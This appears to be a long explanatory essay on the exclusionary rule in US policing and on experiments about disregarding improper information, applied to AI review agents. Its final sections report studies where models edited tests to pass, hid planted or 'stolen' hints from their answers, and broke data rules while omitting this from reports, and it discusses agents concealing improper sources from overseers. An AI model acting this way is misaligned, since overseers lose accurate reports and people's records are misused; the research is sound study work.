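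The number of search warrants is a better measure, because a complying officer would apply for a warrant instead of searching unlawfully. Canon cites research by the political scientist Michael Ban, who found that warrants in Boston rose from about 100 a year before *Mapp* to nearly 1,000 by 1963, and in Cincinnati from almost none to about 100. Boston's increase is hard to explain without *Mapp*. But Ban had no count of searches without a warrant, so Boston police may still have made many unlawful searches.

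A 1963 survey by Stuart Nagel shows why a comparison group is useful. He asked police chiefs, prosecutors, judges, defence lawyers and civil liberties officials whether police were following the search rules more closely than in 1960. In states that had just adopted exclusion, 75% said yes, but so did 57% in states that had applied it all along. The new rule may therefore explain only the 18-point difference. The survey also recorded only opinions, and just 113 of the 250 people Nagel wrote to responded.

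### Chicago, where the rule was already old

Illinois courts adopted exclusion in the 1920s, so Chicago police had decades to adjust to it. Oaks found that on 12 sample days in 1969, judges suppressed the evidence against 45% of gambling defendants, 33% of narcotics defendants and 24% of concealed-weapons defendants, and the cases against them then failed. He concluded that unlawful searches were common for these offences.

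In Washington, D.C., judges suppressed evidence for only 1% of defendants charged with weapons felonies and 4% of those charged with narcotics felonies. Prosecutors there reviewed cases before they reached court and could drop those with an unlawful search, while Chicago's prosecutors did almost no screening. The same amount of unlawful searching could therefore produce very different suppression rates in the two cities, so Washington's low rates don't show that its police behaved better.

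Spiotto (1973), in *Search and Seizure*, noted that motions to suppress had become more common in Chicago narcotics cases since 1950, and argued that an effective rule would have made them rarer. But motions may have increased simply because more defendants had lawyers. His figures on repeated violations are more informative. In June 1971, defendants in narcotics cases challenged searches by 130 officers, and nine of those officers repeated a type of search that a judge had ruled unlawful earlier that month.

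Orfield (1987), in *The Exclusionary Rule and Deterrence*, interviewed 26 Chicago narcotics officers and reached a much more favourable view of the rule. Of the officers, 85% said they always learned when a judge had suppressed their evidence, and most said they usually understood why. They reported using warrants whenever possible. Some admitted that officers occasionally made a search they knew was unlawful, just to get drugs off the street.

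Orfield's interviews with 26 people from one unit about their own conduct can't establish how police in general behave, but they do suggest how exclusion might work. A Chicago officer who had evidence suppressed twice could be transferred or demoted. In 1970 Oaks had looked for a police department that penalised individual officers for having evidence suppressed and had found none. Orfield's officers may have been responding to their department's penalty as much as to the judge's ruling.

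Officers also have to know the rules before exclusion can deter them. Heffernan and Lovely (1991), in *Evaluating the Fourth Amendment Exclusionary Rule*, tested officers' knowledge of search law and asked whether they would do things they believed it prohibited. Officers often misjudged whether a search was lawful, and a minority said they would go ahead with one they thought was unlawful. Exclusion can do little to prevent honest misjudgments except encourage better training.

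### Crime rates

Atkins and Rubin (2003), in *Effects of Criminal Procedure on Crime Rates*, treated *Mapp* as a natural experiment. They reasoned that police who could no longer search as freely would turn to less effective methods, and that crime would rise. They compared the change in crime in the 24 states that had to adopt the exclusionary rule with the change in the 24 that already had it. They estimated that exclusion increased larceny by 3.9%, burglary by 6.3%, robbery by 7.7% and assault by 18%.

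If these estimates are right, exclusion changed police conduct, since it could hardly have affected crime otherwise. The estimates don't show whether police gave up only unlawful searches or some lawful ones too.

However, the largest increase was in assault, which is odd because Oaks had noted that assault cases rarely involve a motion to suppress. Weapons seizures in Cincinnati didn't fall, which counts against the explanation that fewer searches left more weapons on the street. The states that had to change their law included New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts, so anything else that raised crime in north-eastern cities during the 1960s could look like an effect of *Mapp*.

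### How many cases exclusion loses

In 1982 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, published a study of felony arrests in California from 1976 to 1979. It reported that search problems accounted for 4.8% of the cases that prosecutors declined to pursue. Critics of exclusion took this as evidence that the rule was preventing many prosecutions.

Thomas Davies showed in 1983 that the percentage was misleading because it left out the arrests that prosecutors did pursue. They rejected 4,130 cases over search problems, or 0.8% of about 521,000 felony arrests. Using data from several places, Davies estimated that exclusion prevented prosecution or conviction in 0.6% to 2.35% of felony arrests. Drug charges made up 71.5% of the California cases rejected for search problems, while murder, rape and robbery together made up 2.5%. Bandes (2018) cites Davies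 for the finding that courts exclude very little evidence in cases of violent crime.

Peter Nardulli, also writing in 1983, followed more than 7,000 felony cases through the courts of nine counties. Judges suppressed physical evidence in only 0.7% of them. When they did, 22% of the defendants were still convicted, compared with 89% of defendants whose motions failed. About 0.56% of all cases were lost after suppression. Nardulli looked only at cases that reached the trial courts. He assumed from interviews that prosecutors had dropped few cases earlier because of improper searches, an assumption that would have been wrong in Washington.

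These studies weaken the claim that exclusion frees large numbers of dangerous criminals, but they provide much less evidence about whether police obey the law. Few cases will be lost either if officers rarely search unlawfully or if they often do and judges believe their accounts of what happened.

### The dropped drugs

If a suspect throws a packet of heroin on the ground in front of an officer, the officer can pick it up without searching anyone. Before *Mapp*, New York officers had little reason to care whether they had found drugs this way or in someone's pocket, but afterwards the difference could decide the case.

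Columbia law students compared officers' reports of misdemeanour narcotics arrests in New York City for six months before *Mapp* and the same six months a year later. The table gives the figures for two groups of officers, as Oaks reproduces them.

| | Narcotics Bureau, before | Narcotics Bureau, after | Uniformed officers, before | Uniformed officers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 1,468 | 726 | 316 | 330 |
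| Drugs hidden on the person | 35% | 3% | 31% | 9% |
| Drugs dropped or thrown to the ground | 17% | 43% | 14% | 21% |

The dropped-drugs share of the Narcotics Bureau's arrests rose from 17% to 43%, mostly because total arrests fell. Dropped-drugs arrests rose only from about 250 to 310, while arrests where officers found drugs hidden on the person fell from about 510 to 20. The bureau seems to have stopped making many of the arrests that depended on searching people, which is consistent with deterrence. Some of its officers may still have lied about the searches they did make.

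The uniformed officers' figures are more suspicious. They made about as many arrests as before, but reported finding hidden drugs far less often. The share of arrests in which they said the drugs were on the ground or visible in the suspect's hand rose from 28% to 40%. The students concluded that these officers were inventing lawful grounds for arrest.

Police and prosecutors gave Oaks another explanation. An officer without a warrant could rush at a suspect, hoping that the suspect would panic and throw the drugs away. If so, the new reports were true, and officers had found a lawful way to get the same evidence. It is impossible to tell from the arrest reports which explanation is right.

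Sarah Barlow, one of the students, also found fewer reports of drugs in plain view inside private homes. Canon takes this as a sign that officers cut back more on searching homes, where a false account is harder to sustain, than on street searches.

Some New York judges came to share the students' suspicion. In *People v. McMurty* (1970), Judge Irving Younger wrote that police were plainly lying in at least some of these cases, but he couldn't tell whether the officer before him was lying, and he admitted the evidence. A year later, in *People v. Berrios*, Manhattan's district attorney joined defence lawyers in asking the state's highest court to make prosecutors prove that such searches were lawful, but the court refused.

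Later evidence suggests that police continued to lie about searches. In Orfield's 1992 survey, Chicago judges, prosecutors and public defenders estimated that police lied in 20% to 50% of hearings about searches. The Mollen Commission, which investigated corruption in the New York police, reported in 1994 that officers in some precincts called such lying "testilying". Cato Institute (2024) still describes it as commonplace and rarely punished. None of these sources has an independent record of the searches, so their estimates of how often officers lie are uncertain.

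In *Improbable Cause*, Wilson (2010) studied two years of rulings by federal trial judges in Kansas on alleged police perjury. She suggests that the pressure Calabresi described to avoid freeing a guilty person may lead judges to unintentionally encourage police to lie.

A recording can settle whether officers' account of a search is true. *Police perjury*, a 2015 Chicago Tribune editorial, describes a hearing where officers told a judge that they found marijuana in a lawful car search and then arrested the driver, Sperling. Dashboard video showed them frisking him, handcuffing him and taking him to a police car before they searched his car. The officers were right about the drugs, and without the video the judge would have had little reason to doubt the rest of their account.

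### Parallel construction

Police can also hide a source without lying about the search. In August 2013, Reuters reported that the Special Operations Division, a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, passed on leads from intelligence intercepts, wiretaps, informants and a large database of telephone records. An agent might learn only that a certain vehicle would be at a certain truck stop. Local police would then find a reason to stop the vehicle, such as a traffic offence, and have a dog sniff it for drugs. The case file would begin with the traffic stop.

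Officials called this parallel construction. According to documents Reuters obtained, they told agents to leave the unit's role out of reports, affidavits, testimony and even conversations with prosecutors. In *Dark Side* (2018), Human Rights Watch described other cases in which it suspected police had used a traffic stop to hide how an investigation began.

The original lead may well have been lawful, and agencies can have good reasons to protect an informant. But if the lead wasn't lawful, the traffic stop would not count as an independent source under *Murray*, because the lead prompted it. Defendants can't make that argument if neither they nor the judge knows about the lead. Neither Reuters nor Human Rights Watch could say how often agencies conceal leads, because a successfully concealed lead doesn't appear in the court record.

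Exclusion adds to the incentive to conceal a source, though there are other reasons to do so. In the expense case, the company could similarly ask its auditors to make a "random" check of the employee's claim. The audit report would describe the receipt accurately but omit the medical file.

### Why the studies cannot settle the question

After 1961, every American state had the exclusionary rule. Researchers could compare states that adopted it at different times, but only for a few years, and other changes soon followed. In 1963 the Supreme Court gave poor defendants facing felony charges a right to a lawyer, so more defendants had someone to file motions to exclude evidence. The Court also kept revising what counted as an unlawful search, so a police department's record could worsen even if it searched exactly as before.

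Oaks proposed comparing American cities with Toronto, since Canadian courts then admitted unlawfully obtained evidence. But he thought that Canadian police faced stricter discipline and a more serious threat of being sued, either of which could explain a difference in police conduct. The threat of lawsuits was itself uncertain. When Canon interviewed police and defence lawyers in Vancouver in 1973, none of them could remember a recent successful lawsuit over an unlawful search. The comparison became even less useful when Canada adopted its own exclusion rule in 1982.

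A more basic problem is that nobody can count the violations. Officers seldom record an unlawful search, especially if it finds nothing. Most of the records come from the officers themselves, and exclusion gives them a reason to change what they write. A fall in reported violations after *Mapp* could therefore mean better conduct, more careful lying or both.

Researchers can draw firmer conclusions when a change is sudden and the outcome doesn't depend on the officer's account. In March 2013, the New York police began requiring officers to write out their reasons for each street stop. Jonathan Mummolo, in *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (2018), found an immediate rise in the share of stops that produced evidence of the suspected crime. This suggests officers became more selective once supervisors could see their reasons, so it is evidence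 for closer supervision rather than for exclusion.

### Measuring the same effects in agents

An overseer who starts discarding tainted flags could see either of the patterns in the New York figures. Suppose an expense agent flags 40 claims a month and cites leave records for 15 of them, then stops citing leave records after the company announces that it will discard such flags. If the total falls to about 25, the company has probably closed off the records, and the result resembles the fall in the Narcotics Bureau's arrests. If the total stays near 40 and the agent's reports now cite "unusual receipt formatting", the result is more like the uniformed officers' reports. In that case, the agent may have found better lawful evidence, or somebody may have told it not to mention leave records. Training experiments could test whether models learn to conceal their sources without being told.

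The Columbia students could not tell which explanation was right, but the overseer can compare the agent's report with the access log. The log also includes reads that turned up nothing useful, the kind of violation that police studies miss almost entirely. But it has to cover every route to the data. If the agent reads a copy of the leave records in an old spreadsheet, or gets a summary from another agent, the file server's log won't show it.

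Complete logs would also allow an experiment that courts can't run. Oaks thought applying exclusion to some defendants and not others would raise serious constitutional problems. A company that supplies expense agents to 200 businesses could discard tainted results for 100 chosen at random and let the other 100 keep theirs. It would log file access at all 200 and compare the two groups' unauthorised reads after six months. This would test whether the threat of losing results makes operators restrict their agents' credentials.

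Even a clear result would apply only to businesses that know someone is logging their agents' access. Where nobody keeps such a log, the police studies are better evidence, and they suggest that some operators would respond to exclusion by leaving the improper source out of their reports.

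## Experiments on disregarding what one has seen

An overseer who learns that a result came from an improper source may still want to use it in some way. To discount the flag in the expense case, an auditor would have to judge the receipt as though the hospital record did not exist. Judges ask something similar of jurors who hear evidence they should not have heard. Sklansky (2013) distinguishes instructions to disregard, which tell jurors to ignore the evidence completely, from limiting instructions, which let them use it for one purpose but not another. Psychologists have tested such instructions on jurors for decades, and researchers have now run similar experiments on judges and language models.

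### Judges

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, gave written cases to 265 sitting judges at five training conferences. Each case came in at least two versions, which differed only in whether they included information the judge was not allowed to use. Each judge saw one version.

In one case, a delivery company's truck had hit a schoolteacher, who lost his right arm, and the judges had to set damages for his pain and suffering. Some of them read that his lawyer had named a figure in failed settlement talks, and were reminded that such talks are inadmissible. Judges who had seen a demand for $10 million awarded $2.2 million on average, compared with $808,000 from judges who had seen no figure. Those who had seen a demand for $175,000 awarded $612,000 on average, compared with about $1.4 million from judges in that comparison who had seen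 no figure. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. The medians moved less, rising from $700,000 to $1 million with the high demand and falling from $600,000 to $500,000 with the low one, so the effect on a typical judge was smaller than the averages suggest.

Another case is closer to the expense flag because the forbidden information was nearly decisive. A consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer's credit. Some judges first had to rule on whether the studio could have a recording in which he admitted to his lawyer that he had never asked for the credit. Among judges who knew nothing of the recording, 25 of 45 (56%) found for the consultant. Among those who ruled that it was confidential and therefore unusable, 7 of 24 (29%) did, compared with 3 of the 12 (25%) who let the studio have it.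 Judges who excluded the recording seem to have decided the case much as those who allowed it did, although 12 judges are too few to be confident of this.

The judges' choice to exclude the recording doesn't explain the gap. Those who excluded it might have differed from the others to begin with, but of all 36 judges who read the admission, 10 (28%) found for the consultant.

The judges also had trouble setting aside an alleged rape victim's sexual history, a plaintiff's criminal record, and facts that prosecutors had promised not to use at sentencing. The sentencing facts, like the medical-leave file, came with a promise of limited use.

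The judges did resist the influence of what they knew in two tasks, both about police conduct. In one, police had obtained a confession after the suspect asked for a lawyer. *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), a blog post about the study, reports that 20.7% of judges who knew of the suppressed confession convicted, compared with 17.7% of those who did not, a difference that could easily be chance. In the other, judges decided whether police had good enough grounds for a search, and knowing what the search had found did not sway them.

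This counts somewhat against Calabresi's view that judges stretch the law in borderline cases to avoid freeing the guilty, though the judges were answering a questionnaire, so their decisions couldn't free anyone dangerous. Criminal judges may have done better here because they constantly rule on searches and confessions and have precedents to guide them, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. An expenses auditor has no comparable practice at ignoring hospital records.

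Wistrich and colleagues doubt that judges can tell which information they are able to ignore, and suggest that judges should sometimes withdraw from a case even if they feel unaffected. A few judges in the recording case also thought of withdrawing, and one added a box labelled "recuse self" to the questionnaire and ticked it.

### Jurors and the reason for the instruction

The largest body of research concerns jurors. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. It found that inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favoured. Telling jurors to ignore the evidence still left a small but robust effect, according to passages quoted in Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*. When the evidence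 favoured the prosecution, instructions worked less well if the judge gave no reason or said that the evidence was illegally obtained.

Kassin and Sommers (1997), in *Inadmissible testimony, instructions to disregard, and the jury*, tested whether the reason for excluding evidence affects verdicts. Mock jurors learned of an incriminating wiretap that the judge had ruled inadmissible, either because it was illegal or because it was unreliable. Those told it was illegal were more likely to convict than those told it was unreliable. Jurors seem to care more about whether evidence is true than about whether the rules allow it.

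This is awkward for anyone who wants to discount the hospital record, because the only honest reason to ignore it is that the company had no right to use it. A manager might get better compliance by falsely telling the auditor that the record could be wrong.

Jurors can also award less to the victim of an unlawful search when they know the victim is guilty. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported a study by Northwestern University political scientist Jonathan Casper, in which jurors decided whether police should pay damages. They awarded punitive damages 52% of the time when the search had turned up wrongdoing, even if a judge told them to disregard what was found, and over 65% of the time when it had found nothing or they did not know the result. An employee who sought compensation for the company's use of the medical file would probably do worse if the person setting the amount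 knew about the false dinner claim.

Some experiments find that instructions to disregard information work. After reviewing the earlier research, Wistrich and colleagues concluded that people find information easier to set aside if they don't need it to reach a sound decision, if it is not vivid or emotional, and if they are not doing other mental work at the same time. The most important factor is whether something has cast doubt on the information. In some studies, jurors overcompensated, treating a defendant more leniently than jurors who had never heard the evidence. Sklansky argues that instructions probably work, though imperfectly and better in some circumstances than in others. The expense case has few of the helpful circumstances, because the hospital record is striking and credible, and the auditor may have little other evidence.

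A more recent attempt to improve the instructions had weak results. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, had 322 people read about a shooting in a bar, including the defendant's old conviction, which the law did not allow them to consider. The researchers tried four additions to the usual instruction, in all 16 combinations:

- The defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had raised the conviction because its case was weak.
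- The judge explained that old convictions are less relevant.
- Jurors promised at the start to disregard inadmissible evidence.
- Jurors wrote advice to help future jurors do so.

Only the combination of all four additions had a significant effect. The estimated chance of a not-guilty vote was 48% with none of them and 60% with all four. But a design like this tests 15 separate effects, and the researchers did not correct for this. Even if none of the effects were real, there would be about a 54% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% threshold.

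They then ran a second trial with 624 new participants. Those who got the full package were again less likely to convict than those who got the ordinary instruction, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, one-sided). A bigger problem is that participants who read about the old conviction without any objection to it convicted at nearly the same rate as those who never read about it. The package therefore had no measurable bias to remove and may simply have made jurors more lenient, so the result is at best a reason to run a larger trial.

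### Language models shown an earlier verdict

Companies increasingly use one language model to grade another's work, and the grader often sees an earlier reviewer's decision. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether seeing that decision changes the grade. They wrote 20 tasks, such as summarising a text or reviewing code, and paired each with one fixed, fairly good answer. Eight models then scored the answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The main comparison used two versions of the prompt. One contained only the task and the answer, while the other also labelled the answer as a revision and included its attempt number and previous score. That score was a random number below 4, presented as real.

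Across 192,000 attempted evaluations, seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the earlier score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. Two of the seven lowered their average by less than 0.1, and the eighth model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no clear change. Even small drops could move answers below the pass mark, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. Code review was the least affected task, perhaps because a grader can check code against firmer standards.

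Whether the models saw an earlier score mattered more than how high it was. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 gave 5.0 when it saw no earlier score and about 4.4 when it saw one, whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. Since every earlier score was a failing one, the models may have been reacting to the rejection, not the number. That is arguably sensible, because a real rejection is evidence of a fault, but it still means the second grade isn't independent of the first.

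The researchers tried two remedies on one summarising task with GPT-4.1. Asking the model to work through the criteria step by step increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points. When the model was instead warned that the history was for tracking only and must not influence the score, the drop was 0.46 points.

They also used real data from a system that checks marketing messages against content rules, where people had already established the correct labels. GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 messages that an earlier model had mislabeled. It corrected 22% of them when it did not see the wrong label but only 11% when it did. On another 219 messages, its accuracy fell from 76% to 68% when the prompt contained a false label. A warning did help here, keeping accuracy at 74% with or without the false label. But it did not fully remove the label's effect in the first group, where the warned model corrected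 30% of the errors without the old label and 23% with it.

An earlier check can also mislead a model by failing to mention a problem. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether four models could catch answers that cited an internet standard after a newer one had replaced it. Given only the texts of both documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each caught 23 of 24 such faults. Adding a line from an incomplete register that wrongly listed the old standard as in force reduced this to 1 for Gemini and 9 for GPT-5.5. When warned that the register was incomplete, three of the four models regained most of the catches they had lost, though false alarms also rose.

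This warning may have worked better because it gave the models a reason to doubt the information, as the wiretap's unreliability did for jurors. The warning about earlier scores only told the grader to disregard them. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

### Signals that models ignored

Some newer models seem to be much better at setting information aside. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models everyday situations and asked how likely an outcome was. In separate requests, Jhang told the models what had happened and asked them to set that aside and predict from the situation alone. People who know an outcome usually overestimate how predictable it was, but GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the known outcome slightly less likely than they had without knowing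 it.

The instruction contributed to this for some models. Without it, Sonnet's estimates were about four percentage points higher. However, the experiment used public test questions that the models may have been trained on, and Jhang had not planned to test for a shift in this direction.

A reviewing model that overcorrects in trying to ignore the hospital record is still influenced by it. It may approve a doubtful receipt that it would have rejected had it never seen the record. The employee benefits, but the company still doesn't know what a reviewer who hadn't seen the record would have decided.

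Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, shows why the same model can seem immune to a planted number in one test and be swayed by it in another. The study measured anchoring on an index where 0 means the planted number had no effect and 1 means the estimate moved fully with it. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B scored exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions but between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. People typically score about 0.49. Bose points out that using the planted number may be rational when no other information is available.

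The same study had scripted participants unanimously give a wrong answer to an easy question before the model answered. The three models tested almost never went along with them. But when the prompt described the task as a replication of Asch's conformity experiment, gpt-oss-120B gave the group's wrong answer 83% of the time on the classic version. Since a few words of framing can change the result so greatly, a company can't assume that a model that ignored a planted signal in a published test will ignore one in the company's own prompt.

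If the model can already answer the question, a planted signal adds little. An overseer can expect the same in the expense case. If the receipt is plainly forged, the reviewer will probably reach the same decision with or without the hospital record. The record will have the most influence when the receipt is ambiguous, which is also when the overseer most needs to know what the receipt alone would have shown.

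### Asking a copy that has not seen it

A person can't unlearn a fact to find out what they would have thought without it, but one can put the question to a fresh copy of a language model and leave the fact out of the prompt. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared this approach with ordinary instructions. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender to make 520 prompts. They also wrote a version of each decision that mentioned neither, which showed how the model answered without that information.

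The table shows how far the answers were, on average, from that blind answer, measured in log-odds of "yes". A distance of 1.34 means the odds changed about fourfold, and 3.85 means about 47-fold. Even a 47-fold change may not change the yes-or-no answer if the model was already nearly certain.

| What the prompt contained besides race and gender | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about them | 1.34 | 3.85 |
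| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted version, with a request to consider only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. But the instructions reduced some average differences between groups, so a company that checked only those differences might think the instructions had worked. In one scholarship case, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by default, then favoured female applicants when told to answer as if it didn't know their gender.

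The last row of the table matters most for agents. The conversation contained a correctly redacted version of the case, but it also contained the original, further up. Similarly, if someone deletes the hospital stay from an agent's report, the agent can still see it as long as the medical file is in its working memory.

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for questioning a fresh copy of themselves. The models seldom used it when its use was optional. GPT-4.1 did so in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and almost never when told not to discriminate. Under the "ignore" instruction, a third of GPT-4.1's calls still contained a gendered pronoun, as did over three-quarters of Qwen's.

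The results were much better when the researchers wrote the redacted question themselves and gave both models the copy's answer, which the models mostly adopted. Their answers were closer to the blind ones than under any instruction and no longer significantly favoured any group.

The models deferred less reliably when the user had something at stake. In a second experiment, they had to take sides in 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over cleaning. Both models leaned heavily towards whichever side the prompt called "my side". Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it lean against the user instead. The researchers then gave a blinded copy of each model the disputes with the parties labelled "Person D" and "Person Q", and showed the copy's answer to the original model. GPT-4.1 followed the copy in 79% of cases, but more often when the copy sided with the user (83%) than when it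 did not (76%). For Qwen, the figures were 94% and 89%. The paper also gives Qwen an overall rate of 85%, which is inconsistent with those figures because it is lower than both.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly biased, since they overrode an unbiased answer that was available to them. A model might also override the copy because it reweighs the facts and still finds the user's side more convincing. In either case, the final answer depended partly on information that the blinding was supposed to exclude.

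### Choosing and briefing the reviewer

The evidence favours withholding the information from a reviewer over telling them to ignore it. Instructions sometimes work, particularly with recent models, but it is hard to predict when. A reviewer who never saw the hospital record can't be influenced by it, whatever their character or training. The company should therefore give the receipt and the ledger to an auditor who has not heard about the flag, or to a fresh copy of the model without the first agent's memory.

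The blind reviewer's decision should stand. If the exposed auditor or agent consults the blind reviewer but makes the final decision, what it saw can influence the outcome again. GPT-4.1 overrode its blinded copy in about a fifth of the disputes, even though it was told in most conditions to set the user's identity aside.

Leaving out the medical file is not enough if something else reveals the answer. A reviewer who receives a single claim marked "please look again" can infer that someone was suspicious. In the creative writing test by Kapetanovic and colleagues, calling the answer a revision lowered GPT-4.1's score from 5.0 to 4.8, even with no earlier score. The company could mix the claim in with others that nobody has questioned. It should also check for other clues, such as a time sheet that gives "hospital" as the reason for an absence.

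The same precautions apply to whoever judges the new result when the company re-runs the agent without the medical file. Someone who knows that the first run found a false claim may read an ambiguous second result as confirmation, so they should record their decision on the second result before seeing the first. The court in *United States v. North* similarly wanted a record of what witnesses knew before they heard North's testimony. The experiments on judges support the court's caution about relying on people to separate afterwards what they already knew from what they heard.

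If a blind auditor approves the dinner, the company has to pay for it, which instructions to disregard the hospital record are partly meant to avoid. A manager who would overrule the auditor in that case has not really agreed to discount the record, and it would be more honest to admit this before the review than after.

In a small firm, everyone may already know about the hospital stay, so an instruction to ignore it may be the only option. As with the redaction test, the company needs to have set its standard for refusing claims beforehand. A company that relies on a model can also test the instruction first. It can take old claims whose correct outcome it knows, add an invented medical note to half the prompts, and tell the model to ignore the note. If the refusal rate differs between prompts with and without the note, the instruction is not working for that model and task.

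## Experiments on disclosure and on penalties in training

An overseer has to know that an agent used an improper input before discarding the tainted result, discounting it or sending it to a blind reviewer. An access log may show that the agent opened a file, but logs have gaps and don't show whether the agent used what it opened. The agent may also disclose the use in its final report or in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Experiments since 2025 have measured how often models mention an input that changed their answer, and how rewards and penalties in training affect what they mention.

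### Planting an answer in the prompt

In the standard experiment, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint in the prompt that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, so an accurate account of its reasoning should mention the hint. The researcher then checks whether the model's account mentions it.

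In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 questions containing one of six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. For the hint that presented the answer as obtained through unauthorised access to a system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models are now old, but researchers still use the method.

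*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied it to 12 open-weight models from nine families, using 498 questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. All the hints for a given question pointed to the same wrong answer. Text hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then read the reasoning in each case and judged whether it depended on the hint rather than just mentioning it. A second method searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and had three other models vote on the cases where it found none.

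In the companion paper *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords related to each hint. The table combines results from the two papers.

| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Disclosed in reasoning, Claude's judgment | Disclosed in reasoning, second method | Keywords in reasoning but not in answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
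| The answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% | 62.7% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% | 56.2% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% | 55.4% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% | 38.7% |
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% | 72.2% |

The models switched to the supposedly stolen answer in about 54% of attempts, even though it was wrong. As judged by Claude, they disclosed this hint more often than any other, perhaps because, as Young suggests, their training encouraged them to point out ethical violations. But they did so mostly in their reasoning. Only about a fifth of the final answers mentioned the unauthorised access, so an overseer who read only the answers would have missed the rest. GPT-OSS-120B was the most extreme case, with hint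 keywords in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its 819 answers across all hint types.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. For the professor hint, the two ways of judging the reasoning give rates 43 percentage points apart, largely because a model can mention the professor without saying that the professor's opinion decided the answer. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the 2025 study, possibly because Young's hints were more explicit. The keyword search also misses paraphrases. Nobody asked the models to list their sources, so an expense agent that had to name every file it relied on might disclose more.

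Disclosure could also be less likely in the expense case because the medical file was accurate and led to a correct flag, whereas the planted hints were false. Young cites a 2025 experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, they will be least likely to disclose an improper input when it has helped them get the right answer.

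### Reviewers that omit their reasons

Similar gaps appear when a model judges work by people or other models. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two texts and briefly explain why. They gave the texts invented labels, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, then swapped the labels. A judge that considered only the writing would choose the same text both times.

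On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first text 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's preference shifted by 71 points. Neither model's explanations mentioned the dates. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B cited the date in 46% and 57% of their explanations on factual questions, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. The explanations almost never mentioned labels about who wrote the text, such as a human, an expert or an AI.

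These models are older and the researchers asked them for only a short justification, so newer reviewers may do better. Still, if a reviewing model in the expense case knows about the hospital stay and gives three sensible objections to the receipt, those objections don't show that it ignored the stay. The redaction test has the same weakness because it relies on an agent's stated reasons.

### Agents' reports on their own work

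Agents that carry out longer tasks usually finish with a report, a natural place to disclose a problem. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. A program that followed the specification would therefore fail that test. A model counted as cheating if it edited the test file or wrote special code to pass the wrong test.

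Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. These three models identified the contradiction in their reasoning 95% of the time, but clearly disclosed it in their reports only 27% of the time. Breaking a test is different from reading a forbidden file, but in both cases the overseer has to deal with an agent that recognised the problem and left it out of its report.

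In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied rules closer to the one in the expense case, such as not sending out the records of people who had withdrawn consent. They gave 12 open models tasks in simulated organisations that couldn't be finished without breaking a rule, and told them to keep going until they finished. The agents broke 43.6% of rules that appeared only in an internal document, compared with 8.5% when the user stated the same rule in the task. Nearly all the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen, and in 89% of a sample the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The agents' final reports often didn't mention the violation.

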